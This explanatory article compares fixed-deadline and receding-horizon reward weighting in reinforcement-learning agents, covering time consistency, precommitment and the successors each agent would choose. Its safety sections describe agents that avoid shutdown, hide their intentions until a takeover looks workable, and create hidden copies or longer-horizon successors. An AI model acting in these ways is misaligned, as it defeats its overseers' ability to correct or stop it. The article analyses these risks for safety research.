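# Fixed-deadline and receding-horizon agents, and the successors each would choose

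## Two ways to give an agent a short horizon

An agent's time horizon is the stretch of the future whose outcomes count in its decisions. Some AI safety researchers have proposed keeping it short, reasoning that a system with nothing to gain next year has no reason to scheme for next year. A designer can do this by setting a date after which nothing counts, or by giving the agent a window of constant length that moves forward with time. An agent whose deadline is three days away and an agent that always looks three days ahead can put the same weights on the same rewards at that moment. Their weights diverge as time passes, and the two agents would want different things from their successors.

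### Steps, rewards and weights

The usual setting is reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns or plans from a numerical score. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent takes an action, and its surroundings return an observation and a number, the reward. The agent tries to make the sum of its rewards as large as possible, but someone has to settle which rewards enter the sum and how much each one counts. Discount weights settle that. Write $w_k(t)$ for the weight that an agent standing at step $k$ puts on the reward $r_t$ that arrives at step $t$. The value of a plan, seen from step $k$, is then

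$$V_k = w_k(k)\,r_k + w_k(k+1)\,r_{k+1} + w_k(k+2)\,r_{k+2} + \dots$$

with expected rewards in place of certain ones where the outcome is uncertain. Rewards from before step $k$ drop out, since nothing the agent does now can change them.

In much of economics and machine learning, the weights shrink gradually with delay, say by five per cent per step. The two agents compared here use only the weights 1 and 0, so a reward counts in full or not at all. The steps with weight 1 make up the agent's window.

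A **fixed-deadline agent** counts every reward up to a set calendar date $T$ and none after it: $w_k(t) = 1$ for $t \le T$, and 0 for later steps. The date $T$ does not depend on $k$. A **receding-horizon agent** counts the rewards of the next $H$ steps only, the current step included: $w_k(t) = 1$ for the steps from $k$ to $k+H-1$, and 0 for later ones. With $T=10$ and $H=3$ the weights look like this (a dash marks a step already past):

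| Agent | Standing at | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 to 10 | 11 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-deadline, $T=10$ | step 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| | step 2 | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| | step 3 | – | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Receding-horizon, $H=3$ | step 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | step 2 | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | step 3 | – | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The fixed-deadline agent's window shrinks from ten steps to nine to eight, and after step 10 nothing counts for it. The receding-horizon agent's window is always three steps long.

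Suppose a plan yields 1 at step 1, nothing at step 2, 2 at step 3, 10 at step 4 and nothing afterwards. At step 1, the fixed-deadline agent values this plan at 13, while the receding-horizon agent values it at 3 because the reward of 10 lies one step outside its window. At step 2, after collecting the first reward, both agents value the rest of the plan at 12. The fixed-deadline agent's valuation has fallen only by the reward it received, but the receding-horizon agent's has quadrupled even though the plan and the world have not changed.

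### Where the pair comes from

Both agents appear in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003), which sets out AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that acts as well as possible in an environment it does not know in advance. Hutter uses $m_k$ for the last step that counts for the agent at step $k$, and defines the horizon as $h_k = m_k - k + 1$, the number of steps from $k$ through $m_k$. The same formula covers both agents, which differ only in which of these two quantities the designer holds constant. If $m_k$ is always $m$, the agent has a finite lifetime and maximises its total reward over that lifetime. If $h_k$ is always $h$, the agent maximises the sum of its next $h$ expected rewards at every step.

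Hutter calls the horizon the only significant arbitrary element in AIXI. Each option he considers has problems. A known lifetime gives the right answer, but people seldom know it beforehand, because how long they let a system run depends on how well it performs. Gradual discounting replaces the lifetime with a survival probability per step, which introduces its own time scale. A horizon that grows with the agent's age avoids choosing a time scale, and Hutter thinks it fits people fairly well, since someone aged $k$ rarely plans more than $k$ years ahead.

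Letting the horizon go to infinity can leave an agent with no reward at all, as an example from Hutter shows. Suppose an agent earns a holiday of $l$ days by first working $\sqrt{l}$ days in a row, and only holidays bring reward, one unit a day. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for 100. (Repeatedly working two days and resting four would bring only about 73 units.) The longer the lifetime, the longer the agent should work before resting, so an agent with an infinite lifetime works forever and collects nothing. Hutter was unsure whether the choice of horizon would prove marginal or central for planning systems in general.

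The standard names, "fixed lifetime" and "constant horizon", come from *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), which lists them among the common ways of weighting rewards. The first corresponds to the fixed-deadline agent, apart from whether the last date counts, and the second to the receding-horizon agent. Lattimore and Hutter also show that, of the two, only the fixed lifetime is time-consistent, meaning that the agent will still want to follow its earlier plan later if nothing unexpected happens.

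Constant horizons are still common because they don't require guessing when the agent's life will end, and they limit the computation needed for planning. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, gives chess programs as the familiar example: the program looks a set number of moves ahead, gives the position it reaches a rough score, and repeats the process on the next move. The horizon has to suit the task. If reward comes only from winning, as in an example from the 2003 work, a program that looks one move ahead plays terrible chess, while one that looks well past the length of a typical game plays as well as one that counts every future reward. Work on universal agents still tends to use consistent weights. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), for instance, extends its results to sequences that give each date one weight, regardless of when the agent is planning.

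### Why anyone would want a short horizon

Hutter was concerned with performance, whereas the safety argument starts from how a long horizon affects an agent with the wrong goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a 2026 review, covers theorems by Turner and colleagues about agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Such agents tend to avoid shutdown. A shutdown state leads only to itself, so entering it closes off everything else the agent might have reached, and an agent that patient values those options more than whatever it could gain on the way. The review rightly adds that this does not yet show that such agents would disempower people. They would also have to see disempowering people as necessary to prevent shutdown.

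*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) ties the danger more directly to patience. In its simplified model, people might switch off a misaligned agent, and the agent can confront them by giving up a finite amount of reward. The agent gains from confrontation only if its discount factor, the number by which each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight, is above a threshold.

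The model discounts gradually, so its threshold does not convert directly into a number of steps, but the same logic applies with a hard cut-off. Suppose a scheme reduces an agent's reward by 1 unit at each of 20 steps and then adds 4 units at every step after that. The scheme increases total reward only if the agent's window is longer than 25 steps. A receding-horizon agent with $H=10$ never has reason to start it. A fixed-deadline agent with $T=100$ has reason to start it at step 1, but has none from step 76 on, when 25 steps or fewer remain. A deadline therefore removes the reason to start such schemes only when it is near, and it rules out more of them as it approaches.

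Deception fits this pattern of early losses and late gains. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an AI that could seize control of its own reward signal and then give itself the maximum reward at every step forever. Such an AI would have reason to behave well, hide its intentions and gather power until a takeover looked workable. If it ignored the far future, it would gain nothing by waiting. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives a simpler example, in which an agent can press a button to gain 1 unit of reward now but lose 10 units in the next round. An agent that counts only the present round (the extreme case, $H=1$) should press, and an agent that holds back is trading present reward for later reward, as a deceiver does. The post also lists ways that even an agent with $H=1$ might be argued out of pressing, and it warns that training a system on short-term reward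 does not ensure that the system itself reasons in the short term.

Shortening an agent's horizon generally reduces its performance. *MONA* (2025), a training method that optimises an agent over a short horizon and relies on an overseer's approval for the longer view, treats the length of the horizon as a trade-off between safety and performance. Performance does not always improve with a longer horizon, however. A strategy that looks good over a short horizon is sometimes the best one in the long run, while a somewhat more far-sighted agent settles on something worse. The method also does not guarantee safety. An agent may take the first steps of a long scheme because they earn high reward on their own, which can bring the rest of the scheme within its horizon.

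How short the horizon needs to be depends on what the agent can do. These arguments are a reason to expect fewer slow schemes, but a one-day horizon offers little protection against a system that can do enormous damage in an hour.

### Two proposals that name a date

One informal proposal, from an online discussion of AI safety, describes a very capable agent whose task is to maximise the money in a certain bank account until one day from now, and then to maximise the probability of shutting itself off. The agent would get the time from a consensus of satellites or deep-space probes, so that it could not easily move the date. It might do a lot of harm in that day, but the proposer expected the harm to be limited, since gaining capabilities and resisting shutdown are less useful over a day than over a century. The agent might still create hidden copies of itself, but the proposer remarked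 that the copies would have no reason to pursue reward past the date either.

That remark is correct if "one day from now" names a calendar date and the copies inherit that date. If each copy interprets the phrase when it starts up, it gets a new day of its own, and if it reinterprets the phrase at every step, it has become a receding-horizon agent. A critic in the same discussion worried that the agent merely changes its objective at the deadline and might then act to prevent anyone from switching it on again. The proposer replied that the reward did not depend on the agent's staying off. This dispute doesn't apply to a strict fixed-deadline agent, because it has no second objective.

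The other proposal, *Can time preferences make AI safe?*, concerns an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Its designers hope that its utility, the quantity it tries to maximise, comes from answering truthfully. That utility drops to zero at a set date and stays there. If the deadline falls between the time the oracle thinks of a deceptive strategy and the time the strategy would succeed, the strategy is worthless to the oracle. It might even describe the strategy to people if doing so earned some reward before the deadline. This might prevent slow deceptions, but not quick ones. The oracle also needs a trustworthy clock, for which the post suggests a physical process inside the machine, such as radioactive decay, whereas the bank-account proposal relies on signals from far away.

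### Successors

These arguments concern what an agent has to gain by its own standards, but they don't determine what will be acting tomorrow. An agent's **successor** is whatever acts after its present decision and can be shaped by that decision. It could be a copy, a modified version of the agent, or a program the agent writes from scratch. The most common successor is the agent itself, one step later.

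A successor's horizon matters because people have to deal with whichever agent is running. If an agent with a one-day window builds a program that plans ten years ahead, its makers now have to deal with a ten-year planner. *Open Problems with Myopia* discusses a related problem. Its list of desired properties for a safe short-sighted agent includes never turning itself into a different kind of agent and never creating one. These kinds differ in how they reason about decisions rather than in how far ahead they look. Still, according to the post, one standard kind of reasoner fails this requirement because it would often earn more by rebuilding itself.

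The table of weights suggests why a receding-horizon agent might want its successors to differ from itself. At step 1, the agent gives no weight to the reward at step 4. By step 2, it gives that reward full weight and will act accordingly. The fixed-deadline agent's weights on the remaining steps are the same in every row.

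## Which horizons let an agent keep to its plan

### Dates and distances

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a person who draws up a spending plan for several years ahead would still want to follow it later if everything turned out as expected. The answer depends on what determines the weight the person gives to each future pleasure. Strotz's example is the pleasure of drinking champagne on 26 September. If it has a special weight because the day is Strotz's birthday, that weight is the same in June as in August, but if the weight depends on how far away the day is, it changes as the day approaches, and probably rises.

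The fixed-deadline agent's weights $w_k(t)$ depend only on the date $t$, while the receding-horizon agent's weights depend only on the distance $t-k$ between that date and the present. Strotz's model has a fixed final date, so a consumer in it who doesn't discount for distance is a fixed-deadline agent.

Weights that depend only on the date give an agent no reason to revise its plan later, because the agent always gives each future date the same weight. The agent may have such a reason if its weights depend on how far away each date is. Suppose a person gives the present year a weight of 1, the next year 1/2 and the year after that 1/3. In 1956, this person counts 1957 one and a half times as heavily as 1958 and divides some savings between the two years accordingly. When 1957 arrives, the person counts it twice as heavily as 1958 and wants to spend some of the money set aside for 1958. If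 the weights were 1, 1/2 and 1/4, the person would count 1957 twice as heavily as 1958 in both years and would have no reason to revise the plan.

Strotz showed that, among weights that depend on distance alone, only those that shrink at a constant rate avoid this conflict. These are called geometric weights (exponential when time is continuous), and under them a reward $d$ steps away has weight $\gamma^d$ for some fixed $\gamma$. Strotz called this the "harmony case" and saw no reason to assume that people are born with such weights.

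### A test for any set of weights

An agent's weights might also change with its age in some irregular way that is neither purely a matter of dates nor purely a matter of distances. The characterisation by Lattimore and Hutter covers every case. An agent is time-consistent exactly when, for each later step $k$, there is a positive number $\alpha_k$ such that

$$w_k(t) = \alpha_k\, w_1(t) \quad \text{for every } t \ge k.$$

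For an agent to keep to its plan, the weights it gives the remaining dates at any later step must be a positive multiple of the weights it first gave them. The agent may come to care more or less about the future as a whole, but not about one future date relative to another. Strotz stated this condition for weights that depend on how far away a date is. Lattimore and Hutter later extended it to weights that change in any way with the agent's age, and to environments that involve chance.

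For one half of the proof, suppose an agent multiplies all its weights by the same positive number. This multiplies the value of every plan by that number, so the best plan is still the best.

The other half of the proof must show that an agent whose weights fail the test will change its preference between steps for at least one choice. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) shows this by constructing such a choice. If the weights at a later step $k$ are not a multiple of the weights at step 1, then there are two future dates, $t_1$ and $t_2$, whose relative weight has changed between the two steps. The agent chooses between a reward of $r$ at the earlier date $t_1$ and a reward of 1 at the later date $t_2$. At step 1, it prefers the earlier reward if $r$ is greater than $w_1(t_2)/w_1(t_1)$. At step $k$, it prefers the earlier reward if $r$ is greater than $w_k(t_2)/w_k(t_1)$.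 These thresholds differ, so if $r$ is halfway between them, the agent prefers the earlier reward at one step and the later reward at the other.

Suppose an agent with the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 from the savings example can choose between 7 units at step 2 and 12 units at step 3. At step 1, it values these at 3.5 and 4, so it plans to wait. At step 2, it values them at 7 and 6, so it takes the 7.

Dates with a weight of zero need separate treatment because the ratios may not exist. If a date counts for one self but not for another, Lattimore and Hutter consider a choice between a reward on that date and nothing. One self wants the reward and the other is indifferent. This violates their definition of consistency, which requires both selves to regard exactly the same plans as best.

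Strotz's result follows from two equations. If weights depend only on distance, step $t+1$ has the same weight seen from step 2 as step $t$ has seen from step 1, so $w_2(t+1) = w_1(t)$. Consistency requires $w_2(t+1) = \alpha_2 w_1(t+1)$. Together these give $w_1(t+1) = w_1(t)/\alpha_2$, so every weight is the same fraction of the one before it.

### The two agents under the test

The fixed-deadline agent with $T=10$ passes. Its weights on the dates still to come never change, so the multiple $\alpha_k$ is always 1.

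The receding-horizon agent with $H=3$ fails as soon as it reaches step 2. The weight of step 4 is 0 from step 1 but 1 from step 2, and no value of $\alpha_2$ can be multiplied by 0 to give 1.

The failure shows up in behaviour if the receding-horizon agent must choose at step 3 between 1 unit immediately and 10 units at step 4. At step 1, the agent wants its later self to take the single unit, because the 10 units lie outside its window. By step 2, it wants to wait for the 10 units. At every step, the fixed-deadline agent wants to wait for the 10 units.

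A consistent agent can still be short-sighted. Given a choice between 1 unit at step 10 and 10 units at step 11, an agent with a fixed deadline at step 10 takes the single unit. An outside observer may find this foolish, but all of the agent's earlier selves would approve.

Researchers sometimes choose a fixed lifetime for this reason. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) studies agents that are part of the world they predict. It gives these agents a fixed finite lifetime and has them compute each decision by working through the decisions that will follow it. The fixed lifetime keeps the relative weights on future time steps consistent. The method of computation matters because an agent can also drift from its plan by wrongly predicting its own actions.

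### A moving view without a moving cut-off

An agent can look a roughly constant distance ahead and still be consistent, as geometric discounting shows. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the agent looks about 10 to 20 steps ahead, according to Hutter, and its horizon moves forward with it at every step.

A reward at step 30 has a weight of $0.95^{29}$, or about 0.23, when seen from step 1, and $0.95^{28}$, or about 0.24, when seen from step 2. Moving forward one step raises the weight of every future reward by the same factor, 1/0.95, so a reward at step 31 is still worth 95 per cent as much as the same reward at step 30. When the receding-horizon agent moves forward one step, the weight of a single date jumps from 0 to 1 while the other weights inside the window stay the same. The inconsistency therefore comes from the moving cut-off, and the change in viewpoint is harmless.

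Hutter measures how far an agent looks by the number of steps that hold half of its remaining weight. By that measure, a consistent agent's view can shrink, stay constant or grow:

| Weights | $w_k(t)$, seen from step $k$ | Steps holding half the weight | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline | 1 up to step $T$, then 0 | $(T-k+1)/2$, shrinking | yes |
| Receding horizon | 1 for the next $H$ steps, then 0 | $H/2$, constant | no |
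| Geometric, $\gamma=0.95$ | $0.95^{\,t-k}$ | 14, constant | yes |
| Quadratic | $1/(t(t+1))$ | $k$, growing | yes |

The quadratic weights stay consistent because they depend only on the date. They roughly belong to the family of power weights. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIµ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) tested geometric, hyperbolic and power weights on simulated agents that knew their environment, and reproduced a number of the theoretical results.

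Economists have a vocabulary that helps to sort these agents. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, distinguishes time consistency from two properties that people often run together with it:

- Preferences are **stationary** if, at any one moment, the choice between two dated rewards depends only on their sizes and on the gap between their dates. Pushing both rewards back by a week changes nothing.
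- Preferences are **time-invariant** if the agent treats "three steps from now" in the same way whenever "now" happens to be, as though it measured time with a stopwatch and had no calendar.

Halevy proves that any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. A geometric agent has all three properties. The receding-horizon agent has only time invariance, and the fixed-deadline agent has only time consistency. With $T=10$, the fixed-deadline agent violates stationarity because it prefers 2 units at step 10 to 1 unit at step 9, but 1 unit at step 10 to 2 units at step 11. Such preferences are not odd. *Time consistency and stationarity* gives the everyday example of someone who cares about having wine on day 10 in particular. This person violates stationarity but does not disagree with their future self about whether wine on day 10 is a good idea.

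Halevy's result implies that an agent that runs on a stopwatch can be consistent only if it is also stationary. For an agent that adds up weighted rewards, this means geometric weights (or equal weights for ever). A hard cut-off is not stationary, so a designer who wants one in an agent that keeps to its plan has to give the agent a calendar. This is another reason why proposals for dated deadlines depend so heavily on a trustworthy clock.

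### Deadlines at an unknown date

Geometric weights also arise from a deadline whose date nobody knows. Suppose that after each step there is a 5 per cent chance that the deadline falls, and that a reward counts only if it arrives before then. A reward two steps away has a chance of $0.95^2$, or about 90 per cent, of counting, and a reward $d$ steps away has a chance of $0.95^d$. An agent that maximises its expected total reward up to the deadline will therefore behave as if it had geometric weights with $\gamma = 0.95$. Lattimore and Hutter mention this as a justification for geometric discounting, with death in place of the deadline. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, similarly interpret the usual discount factor in reinforcement learning as the chance that an episode continues for another step.

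Such an agent always expects 20 more steps to count, including the current one, however long it has already lasted. Its expected deadline moves back with each step, much like the edge of a receding window. But each step that passes without a deadline raises every later reward's chance of counting by the same factor, so the agent keeps to its plan.

The probability doesn't have to be constant for the agent to be consistent. Mandal, Radanović and colleagues (2023), in *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths*, show that when an episode's length is random, with any distribution, maximising expected total reward amounts to weighting the reward at each step by the probability of lasting that long. Let $S(t)$ be the probability, seen from step 1, that step $t$ will count. Once the agent reaches step $k$, this probability becomes $S(t)/S(k)$. All the remaining weights are multiplied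 by the same positive number, $1/S(k)$, so the agent passes Lattimore and Hutter's test.

If the probability of the horizon ending is constant over time, the weights depend only on how far away the future date is. With any other distribution, they generally depend on both the present date and the future date. *Time consistent portfolio strategies for a general utility function* (2026) uses a discount function of two dates because an investor's horizon may be an unknown time of death.

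This argument assumes that the agent learns from the fact that its deadline has not yet arrived. Suppose the agent believes it faces a constant risk at each step but is unsure how large the risk is. Fedus and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Sozou, show that one natural form of this uncertainty leads to hyperbolic weights, $1/(1+\kappa d)$ for a reward at distance $d$. These weights fall steeply at first and then level off, which fits a familiar pattern in people. Many would take \$1 million now over \$1.1 million tomorrow, but would choose \$1.1 million in 366 days over \$1 million in 365.

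Whether the agent here changes its mind depends on how it uses the evidence, although economists usually treat hyperbolic weights as a standard case of inconsistency. A year without a deadline suggests that the risk is small, so an agent that takes this into account will still be willing to wait the extra day when day 365 arrives. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) explains that the risk such an agent expects at each moment varies over time. The agent reverses its choice only if it begins each day with its original beliefs about the risk. Halevy likewise notes that a perceived risk in the future can produce preferences that are non-stationary but time-consistent.

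The receding-horizon agent starts afresh in this way at every step. With $H=3$, it plans at step 1 as if it were certain of a deadline after step 3, and at step 2 as if it were certain of one after step 4, although it has learned nothing in between.

### Myopia as inconsistency

AI safety researchers often call short-horizon agents "myopic", but they use the word in more than one way. An informal proposal from 2019 would call an objective myopic when it is not dynamically consistent, which is another term for time-consistent. The proposal describes an objective by how much each decision values each reward. If those numbers can depend on the reward's date alone, with no reference to which decision the agent is making, the objective is not myopic. (Geometric weights qualify as non-myopic once they have been rescaled, since $\gamma^{t-k}$ is a multiple of $\gamma^t$.)

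This definition of myopia does not measure how far ahead an agent looks. Under it, a fixed-deadline agent whose deadline is tomorrow is not myopic, even though it ignores everything after tomorrow. A receding-horizon agent is myopic even if its window is a million steps long. If $H=1$, the agent is also myopic in the everyday sense.

The proposer treated the definition as a first attempt. The definition doesn't exclude a forecasting system that makes its forecasts come true, since a system that counts only the accuracy of its present forecast could still choose one that causes its own fulfillment. Consistent weights also don't guarantee that an agent will agree with its later self when others predict what it will do. Suppose someone rewards the agent today for being the kind of agent that will turn down a small gain next year. Today the agent would like its later self to turn the gain down,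 but next year, with the reward already in hand, it may see no reason to. The disagreement comes from how the agent reasons about predictions.

The 2019 definition is nevertheless more useful than the everyday one for asking which agents have reason to bind their successors, because it picks out the agents whose weights alone put them in disagreement with their later selves.

### Weights that nearly pass

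Real systems round their numbers and cut their calculations short, so few of them will have weights that pass the test exactly. Lattimore and Hutter's continuity theorem shows that small failures cause small losses. They measure the loss by the agent's weights at step 1, comparing the best plan by those weights with what happens if each later self simply does what looks best at the time. With rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is at most the sum of the changes in the weights from each step to the next, counting only dates still to come and stopping once nothing that remains matters to the first self. (With an infinite horizon, the theorem allows the sum to stop early at the cost of a small extra term.)

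The theorem applies, for example, to a program that should use geometric weights but can calculate only a certain number of steps ahead. In effect, it adds a moving cut-off to consistent weights. For $\gamma = 0.95$ and a cut-off at 100 steps, the theorem limits the loss to about 0.12, out of a possible total of nearly 20, because the weights beyond the cut-off are so small that adding one to the calculation hardly matters. With a cut-off at 10 steps, the limit is about 4.8 out of a possible 8.

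The receding-horizon agent gives every date full weight up to the edge of its window. Each step forward changes the weight of one date by a full unit, so the changes add up to $H$ over the length of the window. But $H$ is also the most reward the window can contain, so the theorem does not rule out any possible loss for this agent. Lattimore and Hutter construct weights and an environment for which the loss comes very close to the bound, so the bound cannot be improved much in general.

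The actual loss depends on which rewards the environment offers. If no valuable reward ever lies just beyond the agent's window, its earlier and later selves may never disagree. Lattimore and Hutter observe that game-playing programs with a constant look-ahead seldom seem to have serious trouble, presumably because few strategic games reward a player a little more for each turn of delay. Where the environment does offer such rewards, the loss also depends on whether the agent foresees the disagreement and can do anything about it.

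## What an agent can do about disagreeing with its later selves

An agent whose later selves will want something different can act in three ways. An agent that economists call **naive** doesn't foresee the disagreement, and plans at each step as if its later selves will carry out the plan. A **sophisticated** agent correctly foresees how its later selves will depart from its plan, and can use two strategies. With **precommitment**, it removes or penalises later options so that its later selves do what it wants now. With **consistent planning**, it chooses the best plan among those its later selves will follow.

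Strotz described both strategies in 1955 and thought precommitment was better wherever it was feasible. In his account, people don't use it more often because they are unsure what they will want later and what opportunities they will have, so they will also pay to keep their options open. *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner* (Tyson, 2007) credits the words "naive" and "sophisticated" to the economist R. A. Pollak, who corrected part of Strotz's analysis in 1968.

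### The stopping problem

An example from Lattimore and Hutter shows how much the choice of response can matter. An agent may stop once, at any step. Stopping at step $t$ gives a reward of $t/(t+1)$, which is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on towards 1. There are no other rewards. The agent has a receding horizon with $H=2$, so it counts only the rewards at the present step and the next one. "Self $k$" is the agent at step $k$.

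Suppose the agent is naive. Self 1 compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, and waits. Self 2 compares 2/3 now with 3/4 at the next step, and also waits. The agent always means to stop at the next step, never does, and gets nothing. (Strotz noticed a similar pattern in people whose weights rise with distance at first. They would be misers, saving for a purchase that they keep putting off.)

A sophisticated agent that cannot bind itself has to predict what its next self will do. If self $k+1$ will stop, self $k$ should wait, because the larger reward will arrive inside its window. If self $k+1$ will wait, any reward will come at step $k+2$ or later, which self $k$ doesn't count, so self $k$ should stop. The selves must therefore alternate. The only two patterns are stopping at every odd step and stopping at every even step. Each is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that no self could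 do better by deviating alone, whatever happened before. The odd pattern gives self 1 a reward of 1/2. In the even pattern, self 1 waits and self 2 stops, so a reward of 2/3 arrives inside self 1's window.

With precommitment, self 1 ties self 2 to stopping and secures 2/3, the most that any plan can put in its window.

A fixed-deadline agent waits until its deadline and collects $T/(T+1)$. All its selves want this, so it makes no difference whether the agent is naive, plans consistently or binds itself. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this makes no difference for any time-consistent agent.

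| Agent | Stops at | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Receding horizon, $H=2$, naive | never | 0 |
| Receding horizon, $H=2$, consistent planning, odd pattern | step 1 | 1/2 |
| Receding horizon, $H=2$, consistent planning, even pattern | step 2 | 2/3 |
| Receding horizon, $H=2$, precommitment at step 1 | step 2 | 2/3 |
| Fixed deadline, $T=10$ | step 10 | 10/11 |
| Geometric weights, $\gamma=0.95$ | step 4 | 4/5 |

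### Who picks the equilibrium

In the even pattern, foresight alone gives self 1 everything that binding would, so a sophisticated receding-horizon agent may have no reason to choose a binding successor, even though its selves disagree. But this depends on which pattern the selves follow.

Lattimore and Hutter suggest that self 1 can choose the pattern because it moves first, and that it should wait. But self 2 then faces the same kind of choice. It gets 2/3 by stopping, but 3/4 if it waits and self 3 stops. If self 2 also chooses the pattern, it will wait too, and so will self 3, and the agent is back to never stopping. Moving first helps self 1 only if self 2 accepts the pattern self 1 chose.

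If self 1 thinks self 2 will stop with probability $p$, waiting is worth $2p/3$ to self 1. Stopping now is worth 1/2, so self 1 should wait only if $p$ is above 3/4. A reliable way to bind self 2 to stopping is worth at most 1/6 to self 1, and nothing if self 1 is sure self 2 will stop anyway.

Longer windows give more equilibria to choose from. A self waits if some later self inside its window will stop, and otherwise it stops. The stops therefore come $H$ steps apart, and the first can come at any step from 1 to $H$. With $H=10$ there are ten equilibria, worth between 1/2 and 10/11 to self 1.

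The ambiguity disappears if the chance to stop expires at a known date. The last self will stop, so with $H=2$ the self before it waits, the self before that stops, and so on back to step 1. If the last chance comes at step 100, the stops fall on even steps and self 1 gets 2/3. If it comes at step 101, self 1 gets 1/2. The outcome therefore depends on a date that self 1 doesn't care about, through a long chain of predictions about what later selves will predict.

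Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one equilibrium always exists in their setting, but they count the ambiguity over which one the selves would reach as a further reason to give agents time-consistent weights. They call the question of how the selves would settle on an equilibrium "surprisingly understudied", though some economists had worked on it. In *Individual and Collective Time-Consistency*, Asheim (1997) argued that consistent planning needs a stricter standard than subgame perfection, and connected it to the problem of agreements that a group would later want to renegotiate.

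### Where foresight falls short of binding

In the stopping problem, consistent planning can do as well as precommitment. In another example from Lattimore and Hutter, precommitment does better. Self 1 gives the first three steps weights of 2, 1 and 2, while self 2 gives steps 2 and 3 weights of 3 and 1. Self 1 can take 4 units immediately and end the game, or it can take 1 unit and hand over to self 2. Self 2 then chooses between 3 units at step 2 and a slower option that gives 1 unit at step 2 and 3 at step 3.

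| Outcome | Value to self 1 | Value to self 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Self 1 takes 4 | 8 | – |
| Self 1 hands over, self 2 takes 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Self 1 hands over, self 2 takes the slower option | 9 | 6 |

A naive self 1 hands over to self 2, expecting a value of 9, and gets 5. A sophisticated self 1 predicts this and takes the 4 units, worth 8, which avoids most of the loss. If self 1 could bind self 2 to the slower option, it would get the full 9.

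If self 2's tempting reward drops from 3 units to 1, self 2 will prefer the slower option, so self 1 can safely hand over and get 9. Self 1 now acts differently, even though the only change was that an option it had already avoided became worse. An agent that maximised a weighted sum of rewards with fixed weights would have no reason to do this. Lattimore and Hutter use a version of this case to prove that consistent planning is not ordinary maximisation with a different set of weights.

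### Strotz's formula and Pollak's correction

Strotz had thought that it was. In the 1955 model, a consumer has a stock of goods to spend by a final date, with no way to replenish it. Let $\lambda(d)$ be the weight the consumer gives to a pleasure at distance $d$, with $\lambda(0)=1$. According to Strotz, a consumer who cannot precommit should plan as if the weights were geometric, $k^d$, with

$$k = e^{\lambda'(0)}.$$

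Here $\lambda'(0)$ is the slope of the true weights at distance zero, so the formula uses only how fast the weights fall at the present moment.

A receding-horizon agent's weights are flat up to the edge of its window. The slope at distance zero is therefore 0, so $k=1$, and the agent should count every date equally until the end of its life. The formula turns it into a fixed-deadline agent with that endpoint as its deadline, regardless of the window's length.

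A calculation in steps shows that the agent would not follow such a plan. Suppose it has 100 units to spend over ten steps, its window is $H=2$, and spending $c$ units at a step brings it a reward of $\log c$. With ten steps to go, the formula says to spend 10 units at each. But with logarithmic rewards, self 2 will spend some fixed share of whatever it receives, so the value of spending $c$ units at step 1 is

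$$\log c + \log(100-c) + \text{a constant}.$$

This is highest at $c=50$. Self 2 reasons the same way and spends 25 of the remaining 50, self 3 spends 12.5, and so on. With a longer window, each self spends a share $1/H$ of what is left, until fewer than $H$ steps remain. The formula still fails with shorter steps, because the length of the agent's window still sets the rate at which it uses up its stock.

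The mistake in Strotz's derivation is that it gives each self control over a very short interval but holds spending at all other dates fixed. This also fixes the total for the interval, so the present self can only rearrange spending within it. Over so short a time, only the slope of the weights at distance zero can matter. A real consumer also decides how much to leave for later, and the selves disagree about that amount.

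Encarnacion recounts Pollak's solution in *A Simple Solution to the Strotz Consistency Problem*. Pollak divides the consumer's life at a number of decision points and works backwards, first finding what the consumer would do at the last point for every amount of stock that might remain. At the point before that, the consumer picks the best path among those that end in this way, and the procedure continues back to the start. Pollak then lets the number of decision points grow without limit. With logarithmic utility, the resulting path is the one a naive consumer would follow. It differs from the path Strotz's formula gives, so Pollak concluded that the formula is wrong. Strotz apparently accepted this, according to Encarnacion, and Tyson calls Strotz's analysis of the sophisticated consumer "defective".

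Encarnacion was less convinced by Pollak's alternative, objecting that it restricts what later selves may do and so looks like a form of precommitment. This objection seems mistaken, because the restriction is a prediction that each later self will do what it likes best with the stock it has.

Encarnacion's proposal keeps geometric weights but sets their rate so that the present has the same share of the total weight as it had under the original weights. This works better than Strotz's formula on a flat window. The present's share there is $1/H$, so for a long-lived agent the weights shrink at a rate of about $1/H$, and with logarithmic rewards the agent spends as Pollak's method predicts. But Lattimore and Hutter's result implies that no single set of weights will give the right answer in every problem.

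### When foresight changes nothing

In the logarithmic case, naive and sophisticated agents behave identically but expect different behavior from their later selves. With 100 units and $H=2$, self 1 spends 50 whether it is naive or sophisticated. A naive self 1 expects self 2 to spend the other 50, but self 2 spends only 25.

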